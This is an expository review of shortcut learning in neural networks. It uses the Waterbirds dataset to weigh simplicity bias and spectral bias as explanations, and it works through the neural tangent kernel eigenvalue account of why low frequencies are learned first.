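# Simplicity bias and spectral bias of gradient descent as explanations of shortcut learning

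## Shortcut learning and what an explanation of it must account for

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models, especially neural networks, to base their predictions on a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A standard example is a network that recognises cows partly by the grass they stand on, so it does well on ordinary photographs but fails on a cow at the beach. In medicine, a network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and factored in how common pneumonia was at each.

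*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses both cases and defines a shortcut by how it performs in tests. A rule that fits only the training examples is overfitting. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, so the usual held-out test does not reveal it, but it fails when the test data differ systematically from the training data. The paper's toy example is a set of images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all separate the classes, and a plain network learns to use location. That choice is hard to fault, since nothing in the training images favours shape. Many real shortcuts are more puzzling, because the network uses them even though the training data contain counterexamples.

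Since about 2018, one family of explanations has attributed shortcut learning to the training procedure. These explanations hold that gradient descent finds simple functions before, or instead of, complicated ones, and that shortcuts tend to be simple. In work on spectral bias, a simple function is one whose output varies slowly as the input changes, while in most work on simplicity bias it is a linear function. How well either idea explains shortcut learning depends on what exactly needs explaining, which is easiest to see on a concrete task.

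### The Waterbirds task

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds, in which a model must say whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. They took photographs from a standard collection known as CUB, cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new scene, either ocean or lake on the one hand or forest on the other. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and everything else as landbirds. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the resulting group sizes, which add up to 4,795 images:

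| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The bird is the core feature, the property that determines or best predicts the label in every setting. Other papers call this feature stable or invariant. The background is the shortcut feature, which many papers call "spurious". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two words as near-synonyms, though "spurious" tends to suggest accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" features that a model easily comes to rely on. Training images on which the shortcut agrees with the label form the majority group (4,555 images here), and those on which it disagrees form the minority group (240 images). A rule that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training set right.

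Average accuracy can conceal failures on rare combinations of label and background. Sagawa and colleagues divided the test birds evenly between the two kinds of background so that they had enough of each combination to measure, but they weight the four combinations by their training proportions when they report an average. A model could therefore misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the model handles worst, exposes such failures. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. It reached 100% training accuracy in every group and 97.3% average test accuracy, but its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

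Newer results are better but still not good. Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9% for a ResNet-50 under a somewhat different protocol, and 33.4% after they removed the minority images from training. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, without further training. With an explicit instruction to ignore the background, it scored 70.6% on its worst group. Some of that shortfall may come from a different definition of "waterbird", so it is weaker evidence about backgrounds. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and trained six networks of increasing size. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% to 85.4%, so scale and broader prior training help, but the shortcuts still considerably reduced the accuracy of the best network.

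*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) points out that some landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are labelled as waterbirds and that some of the backgrounds already contain birds. Alavi traces part of the mislabelling to the original script, which searched species names for "tern" and found it inside "Western". If the script mislabels a whole species, the bird still determines the label, though by an odd rule. Scattered errors matter more for theory because no property of the bird can predict them. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) puts the error rate of CUB's species labels at about 4%, though only mistakes that confuse a waterbird with a landbird affect Waterbirds. So "the bird determines the label" is a good approximation for this dataset.

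### Training, margins and linear predictors

Let y be the label, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let f(x) be the number the model outputs for an image x. The model predicts "waterbird" when f(x) is positive. The margin of an example is y times f(x). It is positive when the prediction is correct and grows as the output moves further to the correct side of zero.

Cross-entropy, also called log-loss, turns the margin m into a penalty:

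loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3, and about 3.05 at a margin of −3. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step it computes how the average loss would change with every adjustable number (weight) in the model and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it most steeply. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Below, "default training" means minimising cross-entropy by gradient descent or a close variant. Much of the literature calls this ERM, for empirical risk minimisation.

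The penalty falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training can keep reducing it even when every prediction is right.

A linear predictor is the simplest model of this kind. It multiplies each input number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, so f(x) = w · x + b. The inputs where f(x) is zero form a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of w and b gives every example a positive margin. If one such choice exists, there are usually infinitely many, and scaling any of them up pushes the loss towards zero. The loss alone therefore does not determine which of them training will approach.

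However, a training set is easy to separate when each input contains more numbers than there are examples. A linear predictor can then almost always separate the examples, whatever their labels, by memorising them. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while the Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images. A perfect linear core feature is a much stronger condition, because a linear function of that feature must predict every label correctly, on new inputs as well as old ones, whatever the background.

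### When the shortcut is worth using

"The model uses the shortcut" can describe several situations, not all of which need the same explanation. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) separates them by how well the core feature predicts the label and how simple a function is needed to predict the label from it.

A core feature may predict the label imperfectly. The usual example is Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours, to be sorted into two classes. According to *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), the dataset is built by flipping each label with probability 0.25 and then tying the colour to the resulting label. The digit's shape can therefore predict the recorded label only 75% of the time, and the colour carries information about the flips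 that the shape lacks.

Suppose the shape matches the recorded label in 75% of the training images and the colour matches it in 80%, independently of each other. Shape and colour then agree on 65% of the images, and where they agree they are right about 92% of the time. Where they disagree, the colour is right 57% of the time, so the best possible guess always follows the colour. Alavi's linear model of such tasks generalises this. If the features are independent of each other once the label is fixed, the best logistic predictor adds up one term per feature. The size of each term is the log-odds that the feature agrees with the label, which is 1.10 for a 75% feature and 1.39 for an 80% one.

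Using the shortcut is statistically optimal here. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the one with the lowest achievable error on a given distribution, and default training aims to find that predictor for the training distribution. It uses no information about the later change in colours. A model that ignores colour is more robust to that change but less accurate on data like the training data, and whoever deploys it decides whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the optimal classifier.

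As the core feature's reliability approaches 100%, its log-odds grow without limit, while those of a background that is right 95% of the time stay at 2.94. Once the core feature is perfect, the shortcut adds no information about the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in terms of conditional independence. Given the bird, the label does not depend on the background, so the optimal predictor for the training distribution ignores the background and remains optimal however the backgrounds shift. Statistical optimality therefore no longer explains why a model relies on the shortcut. The core feature is strictly better than a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, and the two are tied if the shortcut is also perfect on the training data.

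**A perfect but nonlinear core feature.** LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study data in which two input coordinates each take the value +1 or −1, and the label is +1 exactly when they differ. This rule, exclusive or (XOR), is the core feature. The four combinations form the corners of a square with the same label on opposite corners, so no straight line separates the two labels. A network with only four hidden units can still compute the rule without error. A third coordinate agrees with the label most of the time, and a linear function can use it directly. Reliance on the third coordinate is puzzling from a statistical point of view, but an obvious possible explanation is that the shortcut is linear and the core feature is not.

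Nagarajan and colleagues give a simple case with two coordinates. The core coordinate equals the label, and the shortcut coordinate matches the label's sign in most examples but not all. The data occupy the four corners of a rectangle, and a straight line that ignores the shortcut separates the two classes. Both features are linear and the core feature predicts better, so neither a preference for linear functions nor accuracy gives a reason to choose the shortcut. Yet Puli and colleagues proved that default training can end up relying more on the shortcut in tasks not much more complicated than this one.

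Waterbirds is hard to place in a single category. Apart from label errors, its core feature, the bird, predicts the label perfectly, but whether that feature is linear depends on what counts as the input. A fixed weighting of raw pixels is unlikely to recognise a gull in any pose, but the type of bird may be nearly linear in the features that a pretrained network computes in its last layers. Theorists build artificial tasks partly because they can decide in advance whether the core feature is linear.

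### Three questions for any account

An explanation of shortcut learning must also account for why networks learn the shortcut first. Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training on Waterbirds early, when the network averaged 93.8% accuracy but got only 6.7% of its worst test group right. A rule that used only the background would average 95%, so the early network behaved much like that rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that *Just Train Twice* (2021), a popular technique for reducing shortcut reliance, assumes that networks learn the shortcut faster than the core feature. An explanation has to predict from the data and the model which feature networks will learn first, because calling a feature "simple" on the grounds that they learn it early only restates the observation.

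Learning the shortcut first would do little harm if training later replaced it with the core feature. On Waterbirds, the replacement is partial at best. Between the early stop and the end of training, worst-group accuracy rose from 7.1% to 100% on training images, but only from 6.7% to 60.0% on test images. The network fit every minority image in the training set but generalized poorly to new birds on the wrong background. An explanation must therefore also account for why the shortcut is still in use at the end of training, when the loss is almost zero and the network has fit the counterexamples. A theory of learning speed does not automatically explain this, because a slower feature could in principle catch up.

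An explanation of shortcut learning must also account for why training favours one linear feature over a more accurate one. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The bird is more predictive than the background, so any preference for the background must come from availability. If both features are linear, availability must depend on more than linearity. The background fills more of the picture than the bird, which suggests that size plays a part. Neither simplicity bias nor spectral bias, as usually stated, was framed to explain such a preference.

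## Low frequencies are learned first, from toy curves to image classifiers (2018–2024)

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the quickly varying parts. Researchers separate those parts with Fourier analysis, which rewrites a function as a sum of sine waves. Each wave has a frequency (how many times it rises and falls over a given stretch of input), an amplitude (how tall it is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the function

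f(z) = sin(2π · 5z) + 0.3 sin(2π · 50z)

is a broad swell that repeats five times, with a shallow ripple on top that repeats fifty times. Almost any curve has a decomposition like this, though it may need a great many waves. Low frequencies are enough for a gentle curve, while a sudden jump or a narrow spike needs high ones too. The amplitudes, listed by frequency, make up the function's spectrum.

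Functions of several inputs decompose in the same way, except that each wave also has a direction, like the ridges in a ploughed field. The output rises and falls as the input moves across the ridges and stays constant along them. In *Spectral methods*, a paper mainly about quantum computing, Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) link this decomposition to simplicity by explaining that a smooth function, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, has small amplitudes at high frequencies. They still describe spectral bias as a hypothesis about how very large networks learn, but the effect is easy to see in small experiments.

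### Fitting sums of sine waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, built a target curve from ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15, ..., 50, and sampled it at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They trained a network to reproduce the curve, using six layers of 256 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. They ran 80,000 training steps, each on all 200 points, with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

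Every 100 steps they computed the spectrum of the network's output. The network matched the target's amplitude at low frequencies first and high frequencies last. The order was the same when they made the target's amplitudes rise from 0.1 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest. The highest wave then contributed 100 times as much squared error as the lowest, so if the size of the error had set the order, the network would have learned the highest frequency first.

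Rahaman and colleagues also nudged the weights of trained networks in random directions and found that the high frequencies in the output faded while the low ones stayed largely intact. They concluded that a high-frequency function needs finely matched weights and so takes up only a small part of the space of possible weights. If so, random weights should usually give a low-frequency function even before training, which matters for the dispute over architecture described below.

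Their mathematical argument starts from the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. For a network with one input, the amplitude at frequency k falls off like 1/k², multiplied by a factor that cannot exceed the number of pieces times the steepest slope. The size of the weights limits the steepest slope, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually. The network therefore cannot fit large high-frequency components until its weights have grown, and the measured weights did grow as it fit them. But an upper limit on high frequencies does not show how quickly the network will fit each one. Later work studied those rates using the eigenvalues of a kernel, which the next section covers.

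This ordering affects how a network handles noisy labels. Rahaman and colleagues trained networks on images of two handwritten digits, with target values 0 and 1, and added to each target a wave that depended on the image. High-frequency noise hardly changed the best score on clean validation labels, because the network fit the digits before it fit the noise. Low-frequency noise hurt the score considerably, because the network fit it right away.

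Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, independently found the same ordering at almost the same time and named it the frequency principle. They saw it in networks with tens to thousands of units per layer and one to tens of hidden layers, under plain gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. The ordering depended on small initial weights. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, the output fluctuated strongly before training and no clear ordering was visible. The network still fit the training points, but kept much of the initial fluctuation between them and did badly on test points.

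### Why the shape of the data matters

Real data occupy only a small part of the input space, and a function can look quite different when restricted to that part. Rahaman and colleagues illustrated this with points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. A position z runs from 0 to 1 during one lap of the flower, and for a flower with L petals the distance from the centre is

R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

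Suppose the target rises and falls 20 times per lap. On a plain circle, the network has to produce a function that oscillates 20 times around the circle. On a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals, the distance from the centre also rises and falls 20 times per lap. That distance is a very smooth function of the two coordinates, so the network can express a high frequency along the curve with a low frequency in the plane.

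Experiments with target frequencies from 20 to 200 supported this: as the flower gained petals, the preference for low frequencies weakened and the task became easier. The same happened in a two-class version trained with cross-entropy. There, two networks that differed only in their random initial weights both classified the points on the curve almost perfectly, but their predictions differed widely across the rest of the plane.

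This makes it risky to guess a feature's frequency from its description. The function frequency of a rule depends on how the corresponding photographs are arranged in the space of pixel values, so "is there a gull?" may not have a higher frequency than "is there water?", even though it sounds more complicated.

### Function frequency and image frequency

Papers on shortcuts often use "frequency" to mean how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next within an image. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this image frequency from the frequency of the function that maps images to outputs, and states that its principle concerns only the function's frequency.

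A toy example shows how far apart the two can be. Take images of four pixels in a row, where one class consists of stripes (1, 0, 1, 0) and the other of plain grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The stripes alternate as fast as four pixels allow, so their image frequency is as high as possible. Yet the function

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄

equals 2 for the stripes and 0 for the grey. It is linear, and a small change in any pixel changes it only slightly, so its function frequency is low.

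In a dataset of plain grey images with 256 levels of brightness, the label could depend on whether the level is even or odd. The image frequency is then zero, because brightness does not vary within an image. But the function frequency is about as high as it can get, because the label flips with every step in brightness.

Spectral bias in the original sense predicts that the stripes will be easy for a network to learn and the even-or-odd rule hard. Xu and colleagues use it to explain why networks generalise badly on the parity function, whose output flips whenever a single input bit flips. Spectral bias in this sense does not directly predict whether a network will prefer coarse shapes or fine texture.

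### Function frequency in image classifiers

For real images, nobody can compute the full spectrum of the learned function, because even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues instead blurred the labels, replacing each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of images with similar pixel values. They called this average the low-frequency part and the remainder the high-frequency part, and split the network's output in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the low-frequency part converged much faster. This held for both a small convolutional network and the larger VGG16, trained with cross-entropy, so the ordering is not limited to squared error or toy curves.

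Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, used two other methods. In one, they made the training labels less certain by an amount that varied as a sine wave over the space of images, then checked when the network began to reproduce the wave on validation images. Networks learned the lowest-frequency waves almost at once and never learned the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily.

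In the other method, they gradually blended one validation image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded how the predictions changed. On CIFAR-10 they used 200 pairs from each class and 200 from each of the 45 combinations of two classes. As training went on, predictions changed more abruptly between images from different classes but more smoothly between images from the same class. This difference was larger in more accurate networks, whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, more data or longer training.

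On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the frequency between classes again rose during training. Within classes, it fell for some networks and rose more slowly for others. Parts of an image classifier's function can therefore get simpler during training, so the usual summary that networks start with a simple function and gradually make it more complicated is too crude for these networks.

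Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also found a connection between the two kinds of frequency. When they made the wave in the labels vary along particular patterns of pixels, a network learned it most readily along coarse patterns, which have low but non-zero image frequency. They suggest several possible reasons, including the design of convolutional networks and the fact that natural photographs vary mostly in their coarse patterns, but do not decide between them. The result gives some reason to expect that a large expanse of blue water would be an easy cue, although the experiment used artificial waves in the labels and did not test any particular background or object.

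### Shortcuts in the image spectrum

Several groups have looked for shortcuts in image frequencies. In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured how sensitive its loss was to each frequency band. The loss was most sensitive to the low bands at first, but within about 20 passes through the data it became most sensitive to the high bands and stayed that way for the remaining 180 or so. Even so, the final network made little use of the finest detail. It classified 81.5% of test images correctly when given only the content below a cut-off frequency, but only 15.9% when given only the content above it, compared with 10% for guessing.

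They then replaced each training image's low frequencies with those of an image from a different class, keeping its high frequencies and label. The low frequencies now carried almost no information about the label, since they ruled out only one of the ten classes. Early in training, the loss was still most sensitive to low frequencies, but by the end the network scored 64.2% on high frequencies alone and 9.5% on low frequencies alone, using the same cut-off as before.

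Lin and colleagues added the same amount of high-frequency energy to another pair of datasets, but tied it to the class in only one of them. Early sensitivities were similar, but final accuracy on fine content was 68.2% with the class-related additions and 15.5% with the others. They conclude that the energy in a frequency band determines how early the network becomes sensitive to it, and that the band's consistency with the label determines whether the network ends up using it.

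That is a reason not to infer what a trained network relies on from what it learns early. It is less informative about shortcuts, because a shortcut predicts the label in most of the training data. Training pushes a network much harder to drop a useless frequency band than to drop a background that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. The loss can also be sensitive to a band before the network has learned anything useful from it.

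Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, varied which frequencies held the easy cue. They divided the image spectrum into four bands and generated four artificial datasets, each with four classes of 32-by-32 images. In each dataset, one class contained frequencies from a single band, which was the lowest band in one dataset and the highest in another. The other classes mixed several bands and were harder to tell apart. A ResNet18 learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when that class contained only the highest frequencies.

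So networks first learn whatever separates a class most easily. In ordinary photographs this will often be something coarse, but it is not always the low image frequencies. This does not contradict the experiments on curves, because a detector for fine texture can be a smooth function of the pixels, as the stripes show.

To find shortcuts in photographs, Wang and colleagues removed frequencies one at a time from images in ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. A ResNet18 still recognised 80% of the zebras and 80% of the Siamese cats in these filtered images, but none of the wagons. It also classified 12% of the images from other classes as zebras when they were filtered to keep only the zebra frequencies.

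Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the figure for zebras to 6% but raised the one for Siamese cats to 98%. The network also labelled 55% of the other images "Siamese cat", so discouraging one shortcut had apparently allowed it to learn another.

They also tested the networks on drawings, sculptures and toys of related classes, with horses in place of zebras. The ResNet18 classified only 2.9% of the horses as zebras, compared with an average score of 36.7% across the ten classes. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned stripes but not the animal's shape. That may well be true, but not classifying a horse as a zebra isn't clearly a mistake.

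### Larger datasets and textures

Testing frequencies one at a time misses those that work only in combination. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched over groups of frequencies, starting with large blocks of the spectrum and narrowing them down. On the ten-class dataset, they found strong shortcuts for six classes, compared with two using the older method. Searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about nine days of computing instead of an estimated year.

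Both convolutional networks and transformers could recognise some classes from a small set of frequencies. In an extreme case, a ResNet18 recognised 66% of the complete "window screen" images but 94% of those filtered to keep only such a set, so the other frequencies were lowering its accuracy.

These classes did better than average on newly collected photographs and on images with added noise, blur or weather effects, which mostly preserve texture. They did worse than other classes on paintings, cartoons and toys. Of the four networks tested, the one that relied most on frequency shortcuts was also the most robust to adversarial noise (tiny changes to an image designed to mislead the network). "Shortcut" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. A class that can be identified from a few frequencies could just be an easy class, and whether those frequencies are reliable depends on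 how the data change.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the central puzzle of networks preferring a worse cue to a better one. It studies images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. Networks trained on these images based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest image frequencies, which the paper associates with shading and camera effects. Deleting those frequencies from both training and test images and retraining raised accuracy by up to 10% on data of the same kind and by up to 40% on images with simulated fog. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%.

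If deleting information makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary test data, the original training did not make the best use of the available information. The higher frequencies evidently contained a better cue. But the lowest frequencies hold most of an image's energy, so deleting them also changes the scale of what remains. Some of the improvement might come from inputs that are easier to train on, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the removal of a shortcut.

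### Architecture or gradient descent

The experiments so far trained standard networks, so they cannot show whether the preference for low frequencies comes from gradient descent or from the networks. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) replaced the ReLU activation function, which turns a unit's input into its output, with a "Hat" function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

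When trained on a sum of three sine waves, networks with ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped function) learned the low frequencies first, while the Hat network showed no such order. The Hat network also started from larger random weights (standard deviation 0.8 instead of 0.1), and Xu, Zhang and Xiao had already found that large initial weights can hide the ordering. The experiment alone therefore doesn't establish that the Hat function caused the difference, but Hong and colleagues had predicted the result from a calculation for a simplified network with fixed inner weights.

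In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks. They gave each network random weights, evaluated it on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting function in several ways, including its average frequency. Nearly all the ReLU networks produced low-frequency functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. The tanh result fits the finding about large initial weights, which came from a tanh network. The results also fit the conclusion of Rahaman and colleagues that high-frequency functions occupy little of the weight space.

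Teney and colleagues then built a network with no preferred frequency, using one sine unit per frequency with fixed input weights. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network generalises so poorly that they call it practically useless. So gradient descent does not give every network a helpful preference for smooth functions.

Teney and colleagues also ran a test with a shortcut, using images that each showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour. The target was a number proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. Either feature was enough to predict the target in training, but only the colour had a simple linear relation to it. They trained small networks with different activation functions and multiplied each activation's input by an adjustable constant.

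With tanh, sine and Gaussian activations, networks with small constants computed simple functions before training and relied on the colour after it. Accuracy on the digit was highest at intermediate constants and fell at larger ones. Changing only the network, while keeping the data and training method the same, thus changed which feature it used.

The case for architecture has limits. Teney and colleagues describe the constant as free of side effects on optimisation, but it also multiplies the gradient for the weights inside the activation, so it changes training somewhat. They also say that their results do not invalidate earlier work on the biases of gradient descent. Untrained networks have learned nothing, so they cannot by themselves explain an order of learning. Most likely, the architecture makes smooth functions easy to reach, and gradient descent, starting from a smooth function,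 reaches them first.

### From frequencies to shortcuts

Only the coloured-digit experiment relates the complexity of a network's function to its choice between two features, and its shortcut was as reliable as the core feature during training. The experiments on curves and the measurements by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examine function frequency but include no shortcut. The studies by Lin, Wang and Şirin examine cues within images, but they measure image frequency rather than function frequency.

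Spectral bias plausibly explains the early stage of training on a task like Waterbirds. If "water means waterbird" is a smoother function of the photograph than any rule about the bird, a network should learn it first. That difference in smoothness is still an assumption, because none of these experiments measured the function frequency of either rule on Waterbirds.

The end of training is harder to explain. A network that already relies on the background can fit a landbird on water by changing its output in a small region around that photograph. Such an isolated exception requires high frequencies, so the network should fit it late. This matches Sagawa and colleagues' observation that networks fit minority training images perfectly but often misclassify new ones. Yet spectral bias does not explain why the network fits the exceptions one by one instead of switching to the bird, which would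 handle them all together.

Spectral bias explains the least about shortcut learning when both features are linear. In the two-coordinate example from Nagarajan and colleagues, a function that rises steadily along the core coordinate is as smooth as one that rises steadily along the shortcut coordinate, provided the coordinates have the same range. A bias toward low frequencies therefore gives no reason for a model to prefer the shortcut.

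However, the ranges can differ. If the two classes lie 10 units apart along the shortcut and 2 units apart along the core feature, a function can rise from −1 to +1 along the shortcut with one-fifth of the slope required along the core feature. A preference for smooth functions would then favour the shortcut because the classes are farther apart along it, even though both features are linear.

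## Why low frequencies come first: the eigenvector account (2019–2026)

The curve-fitting experiments show that networks learn low frequencies first, but not why, or how much longer a high frequency should take. From 2019 onwards, several groups worked out both using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. A step that corrects the output on one input usually moves the outputs on similar inputs in the same direction. These corrections reinforce each other when neighbouring inputs have similar errors, and mostly cancel when the errors alternate in sign from one input to the next. Training therefore removes low-frequency errors faster than high-frequency ones.

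### From gradient descent to exponential decay

The derivation uses squared loss, which is half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples:

loss = ½ Σⱼ eⱼ², where eⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ

Let g(x) be the gradient of the output at x, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast f(x) changes as that weight changes. If the training steps are tiny, the weights w move almost continuously (researchers call this gradient flow), at the rate

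dw/dt = −η Σⱼ eⱼ g(xⱼ)

The learning rate η scales the steps. When the weights move, the output at any input x changes by the dot product of g(x) with that movement, so

df(x)/dt = −η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) eⱼ, where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

K is the NTK, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Dandi and Jacot (2021) explain in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* that the equation describes the output at any input, including inputs outside the training set.

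The equation is exact, but K generally changes as the weights move. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, so K stays close to its starting value. Researchers call this "lazy training". Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, describe such a network as a linear model whose input features are the gradients g(x) at the start of training. For an ordinary linear predictor without a constant term, g(x) is x, so K(x, x′) = x · x′ and never changes.

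With K fixed, the errors on the training inputs follow a simple rule. Write the errors as a list e, and the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs as a square table, also called K. Then

de/dt = −ηKe

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, and the factor of rescaling is its eigenvalue λ. Any list of errors is a sum of eigenvectors, and each eigenvector evolves separately from the others. If cᵢ is the amount of eigenvector i in the error, then

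cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) exp(−ηλᵢt)

For example, suppose there are only two training inputs, and K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.8 between the two. If both errors are +1, each output receives a correction of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If one error is +1 and the other is −1, the size of each correction is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. These are the two eigenvalues of K, so the network removes equal errors nine times as fast as opposite ones.

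The factor exp(−ηλᵢt) does not depend on the initial size of the error. This fits Rahaman and colleagues' finding that networks learned low frequencies first even when the high-frequency waves in the target had larger amplitudes.

In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this result for finite-width, two-layer ReLU networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on any target. They also proved that a network needs less width and fewer training examples if it only has to learn the parts of the target with large eigenvalues.

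### Waves on a circle

So far nothing in the account refers to frequency. It comes in through the arrangement of the data. Suppose the training inputs lie at evenly spaced points on a circle. For a fully connected network with random starting weights, K then depends only on the angle φ between two inputs. Let the errors form a wave, cos(kα), where α is the position on the circle. Multiplying by K gives, at position α,

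Σ K(φ) cos(k(α + φ)) = cos(kα) Σ K(φ) cos(kφ) − sin(kα) Σ K(φ) sin(kφ)

where the sums run over all the angles φ from α to a training point. K is the same for φ and −φ, while the sine changes sign, so the last sum is zero. What remains is the original wave multiplied by Σ K(φ) cos(kφ). The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and that sum is its eigenvalue. The same holds for sin(kα). The eigenvectors are the waves of Fourier analysis.

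Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer learns. For angles from 0 to π, its kernel is

K(φ) = (1 + cos φ)(π − φ) / 4π

The kernel equals 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.125 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. Because it falls gradually with angle, the positive and negative parts of a high-frequency wave mostly cancel when weighted by it, so the wave's eigenvalue is small. At high frequencies k, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k².

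To see what this means for training time, take λ to be exactly 1/k². An error shrinks to 1% when exp(−ηλt) = 0.01, which gives

t = 4.6/(ηλ) = 4.6k²/η

Frequency 10 therefore needs 100 times as long as frequency 1. When the error at frequency 1 has fallen to 1% of its starting value, about 95% of the error at frequency 10 remains. With the exact eigenvalues for this network, the ratio is about 217, because frequency 1 has a larger eigenvalue than it would under the 1/k² rule. Rahaman and colleagues had earlier shown only an upper limit, of order 1/k, on the speed of learning a single wave.

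Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on one wave at a time and counting the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. Training time grew as k^1.94 for both the two-layer network and a network with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections (which carry signals past some layers). The agreement for the deeper networks is encouraging because the theory does not cover them. The lowest frequencies took slightly longer than predicted, which Basri and colleagues attribute to the effect of the initial weights.

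The activation function also affects how fast the eigenvalues fall with frequency. The ReLU's kink gives the kernel a sharp peak at φ = 0, and sharp peaks contain high frequencies. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* that the eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for ReLU networks, but exponentially for smooth activations such as tanh. By this theory, high frequencies should be even harder for a wide tanh network to learn than for a wide ReLU network.

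### Spheres and binary inputs

On a sphere, the spherical harmonics take the place of sine waves, and their degree takes the place of frequency. The harmonic of degree 0 is a constant, those of degree 1 are the linear functions of the coordinates, and those of degree 2 include products such as x₁x₂. If the data cover the sphere evenly and K depends only on the angle between inputs, the Funk–Hecke theorem shows that every spherical harmonic is an eigenfunction (the equivalent of an eigenvector when the inputs fill a continuous space) and that all harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue.

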